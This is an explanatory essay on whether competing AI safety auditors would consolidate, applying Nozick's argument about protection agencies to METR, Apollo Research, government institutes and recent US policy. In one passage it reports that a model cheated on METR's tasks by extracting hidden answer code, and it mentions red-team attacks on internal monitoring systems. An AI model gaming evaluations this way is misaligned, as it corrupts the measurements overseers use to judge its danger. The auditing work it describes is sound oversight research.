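# Do competing AI safety auditors tend toward one dominant standard? Nozick's argument about protection agencies applied to AI auditing

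## AI auditors and their standards at the end of 2026

In an AI safety audit, an outside organisation tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices, then reports what it found. The developers concerned build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models and publish the results, sometimes with outside help, but customers and governments mostly have to trust them. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, contrasts this with buying a vacuum cleaner. Independent laboratories have tested its batteries against safety standards, so the buyer need not rely on the maker's assurance that they won't catch fire (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

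By December 2026, a small market for AI audits exists, and governments have begun to push developers to use it. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that private agencies selling protection in one territory would end up as a single dominant agency, or as a federation that amounts to one. Auditors sell something different, and whether they would also consolidate depends a good deal on what they measure and who has to heed their findings.

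### Testing a model and checking a company

The older kind of audit tests a model. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a second version without the usual restrictions, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR gave the model a suite of software tasks and estimated its time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

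Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to measure. The model broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long, if cheating counts as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI shared, that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

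The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a policy in which a developer states which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. A newer kind of audit, such as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its assessment of the danger from AI that automates AI research, along with other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Testing a finished model would hardly have shown this, because the question concerned the pace of research inside the company.

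Such reviews vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's document alone and called their review relatively lightweight. In the deepest reviews, auditors attack a company's safeguards to test them. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises from 2026, each three weeks long, against the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

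The case for auditing more than the model itself comes partly from auditors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes two points against testing only the final version. A company may use a model internally long before release, and that use can cause harm. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to sell, or at least supply, the deeper kind of audit. The argument still holds, because testing a model can't show whether anyone was watching its logs.

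### Four roles and three kinds of dominance

METR was the auditor in the GPT-5.6 Sol test. Audit criteria are the written requirements and tests an auditor judges against, and people usually mean these criteria when they speak of an audit "standard". Of the criteria for this test, METR wrote the tasks and scoring rules, and OpenAI wrote the threshold.

A relying party is someone who acts on an audit without having ordered it. For example, a hospital would be a relying party if it bought access to GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had found no critical danger. In the interview with Kahn, Brundage expected corporate customers, insurers and investors to become the most important relying parties, since an insurer can refuse to insure a developer that hasn't been audited.

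The last role is the gatekeeper, which decides which auditors or audits count, through licences, accreditation or an approved list. This test had no gatekeeper. OpenAI and METR arranged the work between themselves, and METR warned readers not to treat the result as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. By accountants' strict definition, this test was not an audit. The wider definition is more practical for AI, where most outside scrutiny still resembles this test.

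The AI auditing market could end with one audit firm, one set of audit criteria or one gatekeeper, and any of these can happen without the other two. METR judged OpenAI's model against OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's models against Anthropic's, so if METR were the only auditor left, there would still be as many sets of criteria as there are developers. In corporate security, many rival firms carry out SOC 2 examinations of how service companies protect their customers' data, all using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A government could act as a single gatekeeper by keeping one list of approved auditors and letting each of them test as it saw fit.

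These outcomes carry different risks. A dominant firm's mistakes would affect every developer's report. If firms shared criteria that left out a danger, they could all miss it, even if they competed fiercely. An auditor that had a dispute with a sole gatekeeper would lose all its clients at once, however good its work.

### Who audits whom

Anthropic is one of the two developers that have said the most about their auditors. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

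A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose jobs barely overlap: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. (Alignment means that a model pursues what its developers intend.)
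- METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

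Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Many of these organizations were already testing models by 2025. OpenAI told Future of Life Institute (2025) that its o3 model had been tested by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with both government institutes. OpenAI still lists Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, as a cybersecurity tester. AISI also tests Anthropic's models. According to its December 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat one of its simulated company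 networks, in April.

The table shows the 2025 list beside the auditors working in 2026. An empty cell means only that the pairing does not appear in these announcements and reports, so there may still have been smaller jobs.

| Auditor | OpenAI's o3, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tester | Tester and embedded assessor | Tester and embedded evaluator |
| Government institutes | Testers (US and UK) | Cyber tests (UK) | Cyber tests (UK) |
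| Apollo Research | Tester | Embedded assessor | |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Tester | Cyber tests | |
| Transluce | | Embedded assessor | |
| Goodfire | | Embedded assessor | |
| SecureBio | | | Evaluator |
| Accenture | | | Evaluator |

METR is the only private body in every column, and its own records suggest that it got there mainly by working with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023. METR wrote twelve of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the makers' involvement. METR's position is therefore strong with two developers and weak elsewhere, although it has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

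METR may influence auditing criteria more than its client list suggests. By METR's account, it prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers then adopted policies based on it. So METR now checks companies against a type of document it helped invent. It also advises the European AI Office under contract and works with the British institute, which is one of its funders. If either body writes binding criteria, METR's methods would start with an advantage.

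Most of the bodies in the table specialize in testing models. Accredited assessment firms, which already check companies' security and privacy controls, are also interested in the work. Avani Desai runs one of them, Schellman. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, grants that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers use them, and argues that assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai thinks an audit needs both kinds of expertise and that neither background qualifies a person for the whole job. Brundage, coming from the AI side, reached a similar conclusion and told Kahn about mixed "dream teams" of people from audit firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities.

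The assessment firms want rules about who may audit. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the rival firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work. The worry is reasonable, but such rules would also benefit firms that are already accredited.

No set of criteria is generally accepted so far. Developers' own frameworks come closest, but each binds only the developer that wrote it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a design based on testing a developer's specific safety claims, and Apollo hopes other evaluators will adopt it. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 covers evaluators' working conditions, such as access and independence, but doesn't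 specify how safe a model has to be. For AI agents sold to businesses, the AICPA and the company AIUC have paired SOC 2 with the AIUC-1 certificate, which Desai says includes new technical tests every quarter. AVERI is also working on standards.

### Where the demand comes from

Until the autumn of 2026, American developers hired outside evaluators largely by choice. On September 29, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. At the top, an independent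 board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

The accord created no regulatory requirements and originally set no deadlines. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no penalty. On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the signatories, listed by the White House as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no one set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

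The January standards concern what a company does to control its models, and the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. They are not audit criteria, so an auditor still has to decide how to test those controls and what counts as a failure. Desai makes a related complaint that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. In effect, the White House has created six buyers of audits with the same deadline, but has not settled the audit criteria or who decides which auditors qualify. That could change, because the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

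OpenAI and Anthropic both linked the evaluators they announced in the autumn to the accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the December meeting published in The Jerusalem Post, names no auditor for any of the six companies.

Illinois has gone further than the White House with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan identifies the audit requirement as the main difference between the Illinois law and similar laws in California and New York. The same article covers a draft US House bill that would require audits twice a year by licensed private auditors. Kahn notes that the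 code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of models with systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing.

The accord's first deadline is within weeks and the Illinois audits are more than a year away, so developers will choose many of their auditors, and get used to them, before any state requires an audit. Will this market settle on one auditor, one set of criteria or one gatekeeper, or will it stay divided on all three? If it settles, will it do so through competition, agreement among the auditors or a government decision?

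## Nozick's argument from many protection agencies to one

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) set out to answer the individualist anarchists, who hold that every state is immoral by nature. They argue that a state punishes people who enforce their own rights without its permission and makes some people pay for the protection of others, and that no private person may do either. Nozick took the charge seriously because he agreed that individuals have rights which nobody may violate, even for the good of society. In Part I of the book, he describes how a state could grow out of a world without government even if nobody plans it and nobody violates anyone's rights.

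The argument has three steps. One protection agency, or a federation of agencies, becomes dominant in a territory. The dominant agency then stops outsiders from taking enforcement action against its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Finally, it compensates those outsiders by protecting them too.

An agency becomes dominant before it compensates anyone. It owes compensation only once it has excluded someone, and it can't exclude anyone until it is strong enough to enforce a ban. Free protection for outsiders would also be a poor way to win paying clients. The order of the chapters may obscure this sequence, since Nozick explains his principle of compensation in chapter 4 and the exclusion of outsiders in chapter 5.

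### Life without a government

Nozick starts from the "state of nature" described by the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. It has no government, but there is a moral law that nobody ought to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Victims may defend themselves, take compensation from the offender and punish in proportion to the wrong.

Locke saw that letting people enforce their own rights would often go badly. People who judge their own cases give themselves the benefit of the doubt, overestimate the harm they suffered and punish too harshly. The other side retaliates, and the feud has no clear end because even a person who promises to stop may still feel entitled to strike later. Someone with a good claim may also be too weak to enforce it. Locke's remedy was government, but Nozick first asked how far people could get through voluntary arrangements.

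The simplest arrangement is a group whose members all come to the aid of any member who calls. Everyone is then always on call, and a quarrelsome or paranoid member can drag the rest into fights. If the group stayed out of quarrels between its own members, it might split into factions, and aggressors would join as many groups as they could to escape retaliation. Most groups that last therefore adopt some procedure for finding out who is right. People soon hire specialists to provide protection, and entrepreneurs sell protection policies at different prices. Nozick calls such a business a protective association or protective agency.

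Agencies discourage private revenge because they don't want to be drawn into fights they had no part in starting. If a client takes revenge and the target's friends hit back, the agency won't protect the client unless it approved the original retaliation. As a result, agencies take over most of the enforcement among their own clients before any one agency is dominant.

### How one agency comes to dominate

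At first, several agencies sell protection in the same area. Suppose that Ann accuses Ben of robbing her. If her agency and his both find him guilty, they have little reason to fight. But if Ann's agency finds him guilty and Ben's finds him innocent, they come into conflict, because hers wants to punish him and his has promised to protect him. Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering.

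- The agencies fight, and the same one always wins. The loser's clients are badly protected against the winner's clients, so they switch to the winner.
- Each agency wins the fights near its own centre of power. People who live under the other agency's power either move or switch, until something like a national border separates the two.
- The agencies are evenly matched. After many costly fights, or after only a few, they agree to let an outside judge or court decide the cases on which they differ. They might also agree on rules about which agency handles which cases.

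If one agency wins or a border forms, only one agency is left operating in any given place. The unity is less obvious with a shared court, because both agencies stay in business with their own clients and prices. Nozick still counts them as parts of one federal judicial system, because nearly everyone in the area now lives under a common system that judges between their claims and enforces their rights. Ann and Ben can keep paying different companies, but once the court has found Ben guilty, neither company will act on a different verdict. By this reasoning, the number of firms matters less than the number of final authorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, there may still be too much competition inside such a federation for it to qualify as a state.

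Agencies might also form a cycle, in which one usually beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Nozick leaves this case as an exercise for the reader in an endnote. Presumably these agencies would have much the same reason to agree on a court as evenly matched ones, since none can expect to win every fight.

Nozick believed that monopolies in other markets generally depend on government intervention, so he had to explain why protection should be different. Part of his answer is that the value of protection is relative. A client's protection against the neighbours is worth less if they have hired a stronger agency, whereas a loaf of bread feeds its buyer equally well whatever the neighbours eat.

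The value of other goods is relative too, and their sellers don't all merge. Chess lessons, for example, help a player less if the opponent has had better ones, yet two excellent teachers can work in the same town. Protection agencies are different because the best competing services cannot coexist. Two agencies that each promise to prevail over every opponent can't both keep the promise, and their competition for customers turns into physical conflict.

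As more people sign up with the strongest agency, clients of the weaker one have more neighbours against whom their policy is of little use. Some clients leave, which makes the policy worth still less to those who remain, so more of them leave. In Nozick's market, a slightly worse agency can't survive by charging slightly less, as a restaurant can, because customers won't settle for second-best protection for long.

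The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder reason for clients to gather in one agency: an agency can presumably settle disputes among its own clients more cheaply than disputes with another agency's clients. That is plausible, and Nozick lists economies of scale among the causes. However, his explanation of why protection is a special market depends on strength and violent conflict. If agencies could not fight one another, savings on disputes might still favour a large agency, but the argument would be much weaker.

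The story also assumes that agencies try in good faith to respect Locke's moral law. An outlaw agency might instead rob people. Others could unite against it or boycott its clients, although Nozick doubts that a boycott would work well. He expects an openly predatory agency to have a harder time than a state, because it would lack the voluntary cooperation that a state gets from the many citizens who believe they have a duty to obey it.

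### A state that nobody planned

The people in this story want protection from their neighbours, and they switch agencies when theirs stops providing it. None of them wants a monopoly. Nozick calls this kind of account an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith's phrase. Such an explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed could arise from the actions of people who did not have it in mind.

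One of his examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing. Each household might only want to live where 55% of the residents belong to its own group, and it moves if its neighbourhood falls short. But every move changes the mix in two neighbourhoods and may prompt other households to move. The result can be a city far more divided than any of its residents wanted. Nozick explains the origin of money in a similar way. The opposite of an invisible-hand explanation is a "hidden-hand" explanation, which traces seemingly unconnected events to a secret plan, as conspiracy theories do.

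Invisible-hand processes can produce a pattern by filtering, which eliminates whatever doesn't fit the pattern, or by equilibrium, where each part adjusts to its surroundings and the adjustments add up to the pattern. The market for protection seems to involve both. Weaker agencies are eliminated when they lose fights, and clients adjust to one another by moving to the agency their neighbours have joined.

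Nozick avoids the more traditional story, in which people meet and agree to found a state because they want one, because it takes the idea of a state for granted. His clients only sign policies with a local business, so he can explain the state without starting from anything political. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* stresses that he calls this a "fundamental potential explanation", meaning one that would explain a whole realm in terms drawn from outside it, if it were the true explanation. It is "potential" because he doesn't claim that any real state arose this way, so a history of states founded by conquest doesn't refute him. A good argument that rational people in his imagined conditions would behave differently would be a serious objection.

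### Excluding other enforcers

The dominant agency still differs from a state in two ways. A state claims the right to decide who may use force and to punish anyone who uses it without permission, but the agency has so far left outsiders free to enforce their own rights. A state also protects everyone in its territory, while the agency protects only those who pay.

Nozick closes these gaps one at a time, with a halfway stage he calls the ultraminimal state. This state has a monopoly on all force except what people need for immediate self-defence, but protects only those who buy its protection policies. A minimal state has the same monopoly and protects everyone in its territory.

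Nozick needs a moral argument, as well as the market, to bring an agency to the halfway stage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the tendency to monopoly accounts for the rise of the dominant association, but not for its right to suppress or control the law-abiding rivals that remain.

Nozick imagines a few "independents" who refuse to join any agency and keep punishing people themselves, including the dominant agency's clients. The agency could ban them from its clients' land, which would leave holes in its territory where the independents live, but they might still retaliate across the boundaries or arrive by helicopter. It could also let them act and punish only those who turned out to be wrong, but by then an innocent client might be dead. The agency would like to step in earlier, but Nozick has to find a right that lets it do so.

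Nozick relies on a right that everyone has to resist, in self-defence, if others try to apply an unreliable or unfair procedure of justice to them. Anybody may stop an independent who decides guilt by reading tea leaves, for example, because that procedure endangers the innocent. People may also resist a procedure if they lack the information to tell that it is reliable and fair. Clients can ask their agency to exercise these rights for them. All of the agency's powers must come from its clients in this way, because in Nozick's view a group has no rights beyond those its members could exercise separately.

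A slightly higher risk of error does not justify banning a procedure. Every system that punishes anyone will sometimes punish an innocent person. Stricter safeguards reduce that risk, but they also let more guilty people go free and so deter fewer crimes. Reasonable people will weigh these risks differently, so they must tolerate procedures nearly as reliable as their own and may forbid only much riskier ones. Nozick admits that this doesn't help when two groups each trust their own procedure and consider the other's very dangerous. They may not even agree on how to settle the disagreement.

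In practice, the dominant agency publishes a list of the procedures it considers reliable and fair, and perhaps another of those it rejects. Its clients want protection from bad procedures, so it has good reason to keep the list current and to cover every publicly known procedure. It punishes anyone who subjects a client to a procedure it judges unreliable or unfair, or to one about which too little information is available.

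Nozick argues that the agency may not go further and require everyone to get its approval in advance. It would then be punishing people for using procedures it hadn't yet approved, however reliable they were, and no individual has the right to do that. If individuals did, a criminal could refuse to approve any procedure and then rightfully punish anyone who tried to punish him. An agency might be fairer than a criminal, but nothing guarantees that it will be, and it can't acquire from its clients a right they never had.

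Suppose an independent uses a careful new procedure to convict one of the agency's clients. If the agency doesn't know how reliable the procedure is, it may protect the client while it investigates the case. But if the procedure turns out to be reliable, the agency owes the independent full compensation for the costs of the delay, which it may recover from the client who claimed to be innocent. So the independent has a claim even though the procedure isn't on the list. That claim may not be worth much in practice, since the agency decides whether the procedure is reliable and has the power to act on its decision. Nozick remarks that only a brave person would use a known procedure that wasn't on the list.

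A harder problem arises if the client really is guilty. An independent who relies on tea leaves might punish the right person by luck, then argue that this wasn't wrong because the robber deserved it. A guilty person can hardly complain that the tea leaves made a deserved punishment too likely. Nozick therefore appeals to what the punisher knew. He argues that anyone who knows a punishment would be wrong unless its target is guilty must first get into the best feasible position to determine guilt. The independent didn't do this, and the agency may punish that failure whether or not its client was guilty.

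The agency claims no special right. It agrees that everyone may resist unreliable procedures and stop others from misusing that right, but only the strongest party can do this against everyone else. If an independent considers the agency's courts unreliable and resists them, the agency, which trusts its courts, will punish the independent, who can't punish it in return. Nozick calls this position a de facto monopoly because it rests on power rather than an exclusive legal right.

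This power gives clients a further reason to stay with the dominant agency, though it isn't what made the agency dominant. The agency can promise clients that nobody will use on them any procedure it considers inappropriate, and no smaller competitor can match that promise. Rivals may still try to win its customers, and it has no right to interfere between two independents who are both satisfied with their own way of settling a dispute.

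The agency has become, more or less, an ultraminimal state. It still doesn't claim to be the only body that may authorise force, though the usual definition of a state requires that claim. Nozick loosens the definition to allow for this, and he sometimes calls the agency a "statelike entity" as a reminder.

### Compensating those who are excluded

Under the ban on private enforcement, independents can no longer credibly threaten to punish clients who rob or assault them, and the agency doesn't yet protect them. Some of them might never have harmed an innocent person. Nozick compares them to a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Other people may forbid the driver to drive because of the risk, but in a society that depends on cars the ban is a serious burden, and it would be unfair for the driver to bear it alone for everyone else's safety.

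This leads to the principle of compensation, which says that people who make themselves safer by forbidding others to do something that only might cause harm must compensate those others for the resulting disadvantages. Disadvantages are judged against a normal situation, so losing one's favourite option is not enough. A person who can't drive lacks something that nearly everyone else has. But nobody has to compensate a manufacturer who must give up the most profitable process because it is too dangerous, since the manufacturer still has other ways to make a living. Nor does anyone have to compensate a person for being stopped from playing Russian roulette on someone else.

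Nozick argues that people may have a right to forbid an action only if they compensate those they stop from doing it. This answers the objection that people either have a right to forbid the action, and owe nothing, or have no such right, and should leave it alone. He concedes that he hasn't worked out the details of the principle and is not entirely comfortable using it in that state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reply to the anarchists depends on an unexpectedly weak idea of rights, on which people may sometimes override a right without its holder's consent as long as they compensate the holder.

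The payment covers only the extra burden of the ban. Suppose a year of taxis would cost the driver $6,000 and running a car would have cost $4,000. The people who are safer because of the ban owe the driver the $2,000 difference, since the driver would have paid for transport anyway.

The agency's clients owe the independents compensation because the clients benefit from the ban. The cheapest way to provide it is usually to supply protection instead of money, but the agency need not give every independent a free policy. It owes nothing to those who could buy one without being worse off than people normally are. For the others, compensation is the price of a basic policy minus what they would have spent on enforcing their own rights and anything more they can comfortably afford. If the policy costs $500, an independent who would have spent $100 on enforcement and can spare another $150 receives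 the remaining $250 as compensation. Independents may also refuse to pay their share and go without the policy.

Clients might then cancel their policies and wait for subsidised protection. Nozick expects few to do so, partly because the subsidy goes only to people who can't comfortably pay and covers only a plain policy. The subsidised policy also protects its holders only against the agency's paying clients, since those are the only people its holders may no longer punish for themselves. If half the population became free riders, they would have protection against the half who stayed, but none against each other. A full policy therefore becomes more valuable as more people leave, so almost everyone ends up as a client.

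Nozick uses a thought experiment to show that the clients' payments are compensation, though they may look like the redistribution to which the anarchists object. Suppose that an agency sells a cheap policy against theft and assault and a more expensive one that also guards against risky private punishment. Only people with the more expensive policy cause the ban on private punishment, so only they owe compensation. Nearly everyone would choose that policy and would therefore help to protect the independents. But they would be paying for a burden they had imposed on the independents, rather than for the independents' general welfare.

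Once the agency protects the independents in this way, it becomes a minimal state. This last step is less secure than the earlier ones. People join the strongest agency for their own sake, and the agency bans unreliable procedures because its clients want to be safe. But the independents are too weak to force anyone to compensate them, and Nozick acknowledges that the people who run an ultraminimal state might choose not to. He assumes that people generally do what morality requires. Without that assumption, his argument explains why one agency gains a monopoly but not why it protects everyone under it. He admits that the explanation would be more convincing if it also gave people some other incentive to compensate the independents. He still considers it an invisible-hand explanation, because people who provide compensation are trying to meet a particular obligation, not to found a state.

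### Why people join even if they would rather not

After completing the main argument, Nozick considers whether it would justify too much. If self-defence allows the dominant agency to forbid risky procedures, perhaps it also allows the agency to forbid people from joining a rival, since the rival might grow and become dangerous. By the same reasoning, an independent might claim a right to stop everyone else from forming an agency.

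To examine this, he considers two people in a state of nature, whom we can again call Ann and Ben. Each can join a protective association or stay out, and each can either leave the other free to join one or try to prevent it. Each combination of choices has a numerical payoff for each person, with higher numbers for results that person prefers. Nozick warns against taking the exact differences between the numbers too seriously.

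Nozick can simplify the choice first. If Ann joins an association, she never does worse by trying to stop Ben from joining one, and she sometimes does better. For example, if Ben joins and doesn't try to stop her, she gets 6 if she tries to stop him and 5 if she doesn't. If she stays out, her payoffs are the same either way. The same is true of Ben, so each of them has two options left, which are to join and try to stop the other, or to stay out. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

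| | Ben joins and tries to stop Ann | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann joins and tries to stop Ben | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| Ann stays out | 0, 10 | x, x |

The letter x stands for the value, to each of them, of living without any agencies. If Ben joins, Ann gets 5 by joining and 0 by staying out. If Ben stays out, she gets 10 by joining and x by staying out. As long as x is less than 10, joining is better for her whatever Ben does. Ben is in the same position, so both join and each gets 5. Nozick thinks x is below 10, because each person would rather belong to the dominant association while the other doesn't than have neither belong to one.

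Ann and Ben both end up with a payoff of 5, so they gain if x, their payoff without agencies, is below 5 and lose if it is above 5. If x is 7, Ann can raise her payoff to 10 by joining an agency. Ben's payoff then drops to 0, and he can raise it to 5 by joining too, which leaves both with 5. Both are worse off than they were without agencies, but neither can avoid the loss alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that both like less than another they could have had. If x were above 10, joining would no longer always be the best choice, because Ann would prefer to stay out as long as Ben did.

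Some political theorists defend the state as the solution to prisoner's dilemmas, because it can force people to cooperate. Nozick points out that if x is between 5 and 10, the state would instead be the unfortunate result of a prisoner's dilemma. It would also be hard to prevent this result by force. Anyone who wanted to keep everyone out of protective associations would need help to have a real chance, and the people who joined together to do this would themselves be forming an association.

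Nozick doubts that convinced anarchists who knew the argument could prevent the state by all refusing to buy protection. Each would see that buying a policy makes no difference to whether a state develops but makes the buyer much safer. The pressure to buy also grows as others join. His prediction covers only rational people who are willing to use force in self-defence and to hire others to help them. It leaves out people with unusual motives, such as pacifists who won't support any institution that uses force, or misanthropes who refuse to cooperate with anyone.

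The payoffs explain why people join an association, but not why they all end up in the same one or in associations that share a court. To explain that, Nozick still needs his account of what happens when agencies disagree.

The payoffs are also based on the assumption that people do whatever benefits them, and Nozick doesn't believe that Ann is morally permitted to stop Ben from joining an association. If she isn't, she can still join and leave him free to do the same. The payoffs are then the same as in the table: 5 each if both join, 10 for the one who joins and 0 for the other if only one does, and x each if neither does. Joining is still the better choice whenever x is below 10, so the pressure to join doesn't depend on anyone trying to keep others out.

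Nozick uses the ethics of war to explain why Ann may not stop Ben. A country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day. He argues that probability alone can't explain this difference. If the neighbour has started the countdown on a new weapon that has only a small chance of working, the threatened country may act to stop it, even if an ordinary military build-up would have been just as likely to end in disaster. The weapon may cause harm without any further choice, whereas a build-up leads to harm only if the neighbour later makes another decision to do wrong.

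Using an unreliable procedure on a client is like starting the countdown, because it already puts someone at risk. Joining or strengthening a rival agency is more like the build-up. People may do it for good reasons, such as self-defence, and it harms nobody unless somebody later decides to misuse the rival's power. The dominant agency may therefore forbid people to use the unreliable procedure, but not to join the rival. Nozick accepts this even though the dominant agency may be too weak to protect its clients properly if the rival turns aggressive.

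## The dispute over whether protection agencies would merge

Nozick doesn't let the dominant agency stop people from joining a rival, so his argument depends on the market to keep rivals small. Many libertarian anarchists doubted that it would. Murray Rothbard, Roy Childs and John Sanders published replies to him in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* in 1977. In the 1990s, economists asked instead whether agencies that cooperate well enough to keep the peace would also cooperate against newcomers and customers.

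### Many arbitrators or one system

In an article Mises Daily republished as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard agrees that protection agencies would turn to arbitrators. He thinks they would arrange this in advance, because fighting is expensive and drives clients away. But Nozick also writes that once two agencies accept an outside judge, there "thus" emerges a system of appeals courts, and every agency is a component of "one unified federal judicial system". Rothbard calls the "thus" totally illegitimate, because the two sides in a dispute need only one outsider to settle it, and that can be a different person each time. The United States had over 23,000 professional arbitrators when he wrote, and he expected thousands more if government courts disappeared.

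Nozick has a partial answer. His argument needs only some common arrangement that settles the claims of nearly everyone in the area, which could be a supreme court or an agreement about which agency handles which cases. Thousands of arbitrators could provide that if their rulings never conflicted, but sometimes they would. If three people claim the same field, and one judge gives it to Ann and another gives it to Ben, somebody has to decide which ruling counts. Rothbard himself says that all the agencies would have to agree on a basic law code against invading anyone's person or property, and that an agency that broke the code would be an outlaw. His market would therefore have many judges applying one basic code. That is certainly not a single firm, though whether it is a single system depends partly on how the term is defined.

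The wording matters more when Nozick turns to the independents, who enforce their own rights. Rothbard asks why the dominant agency can't arbitrate with them too. If it did, Nozick would count them as part of the federal system, so peaceful settlement between separate enforcers could never count as an alternative to the dominant agency. The complaint is fair, and Nozick has no good answer to it. His "dominant agency" may be only a set of contracts between rivals, and he doesn't show that those rivals would have a single policy to enforce. Sanders, in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, adds that the member agencies might compete for advantage, which could make their agreements unstable.

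Two of Rothbard's other objections are weaker. He says that fighting agencies can't all be acting in good faith, as Nozick assumes they are, because at least one side must be the aggressor. But Ann's agency may honestly believe that Ben is guilty while his agency honestly believes he isn't. Rothbard also insists that the dominant agency has no right to stop independents from settling disputes among themselves, but Nozick agrees.

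Rothbard's evidence against a natural monopoly is mixed. Lawyers, guards and arbitrators compete in the United States, but a government stands behind them and discourages them from fighting, and Nozick's argument that protection differs from other services depends on the possibility of fighting. Rothbard's historical examples are more relevant. At the fairs of Champagne, Europe's main international market for hundreds of years, courts run by merchants, nobles and the Church competed for customers and didn't need courts of appeal. In Ireland, by Rothbard's account, protection agencies competed within the same areas for a thousand years before Cromwell's conquest. He gives each case only a few lines, and the nobles and the Church had power that didn't come from attracting customers at the fairs. Still, if he describes these places correctly, rival enforcers can coexist for centuries.

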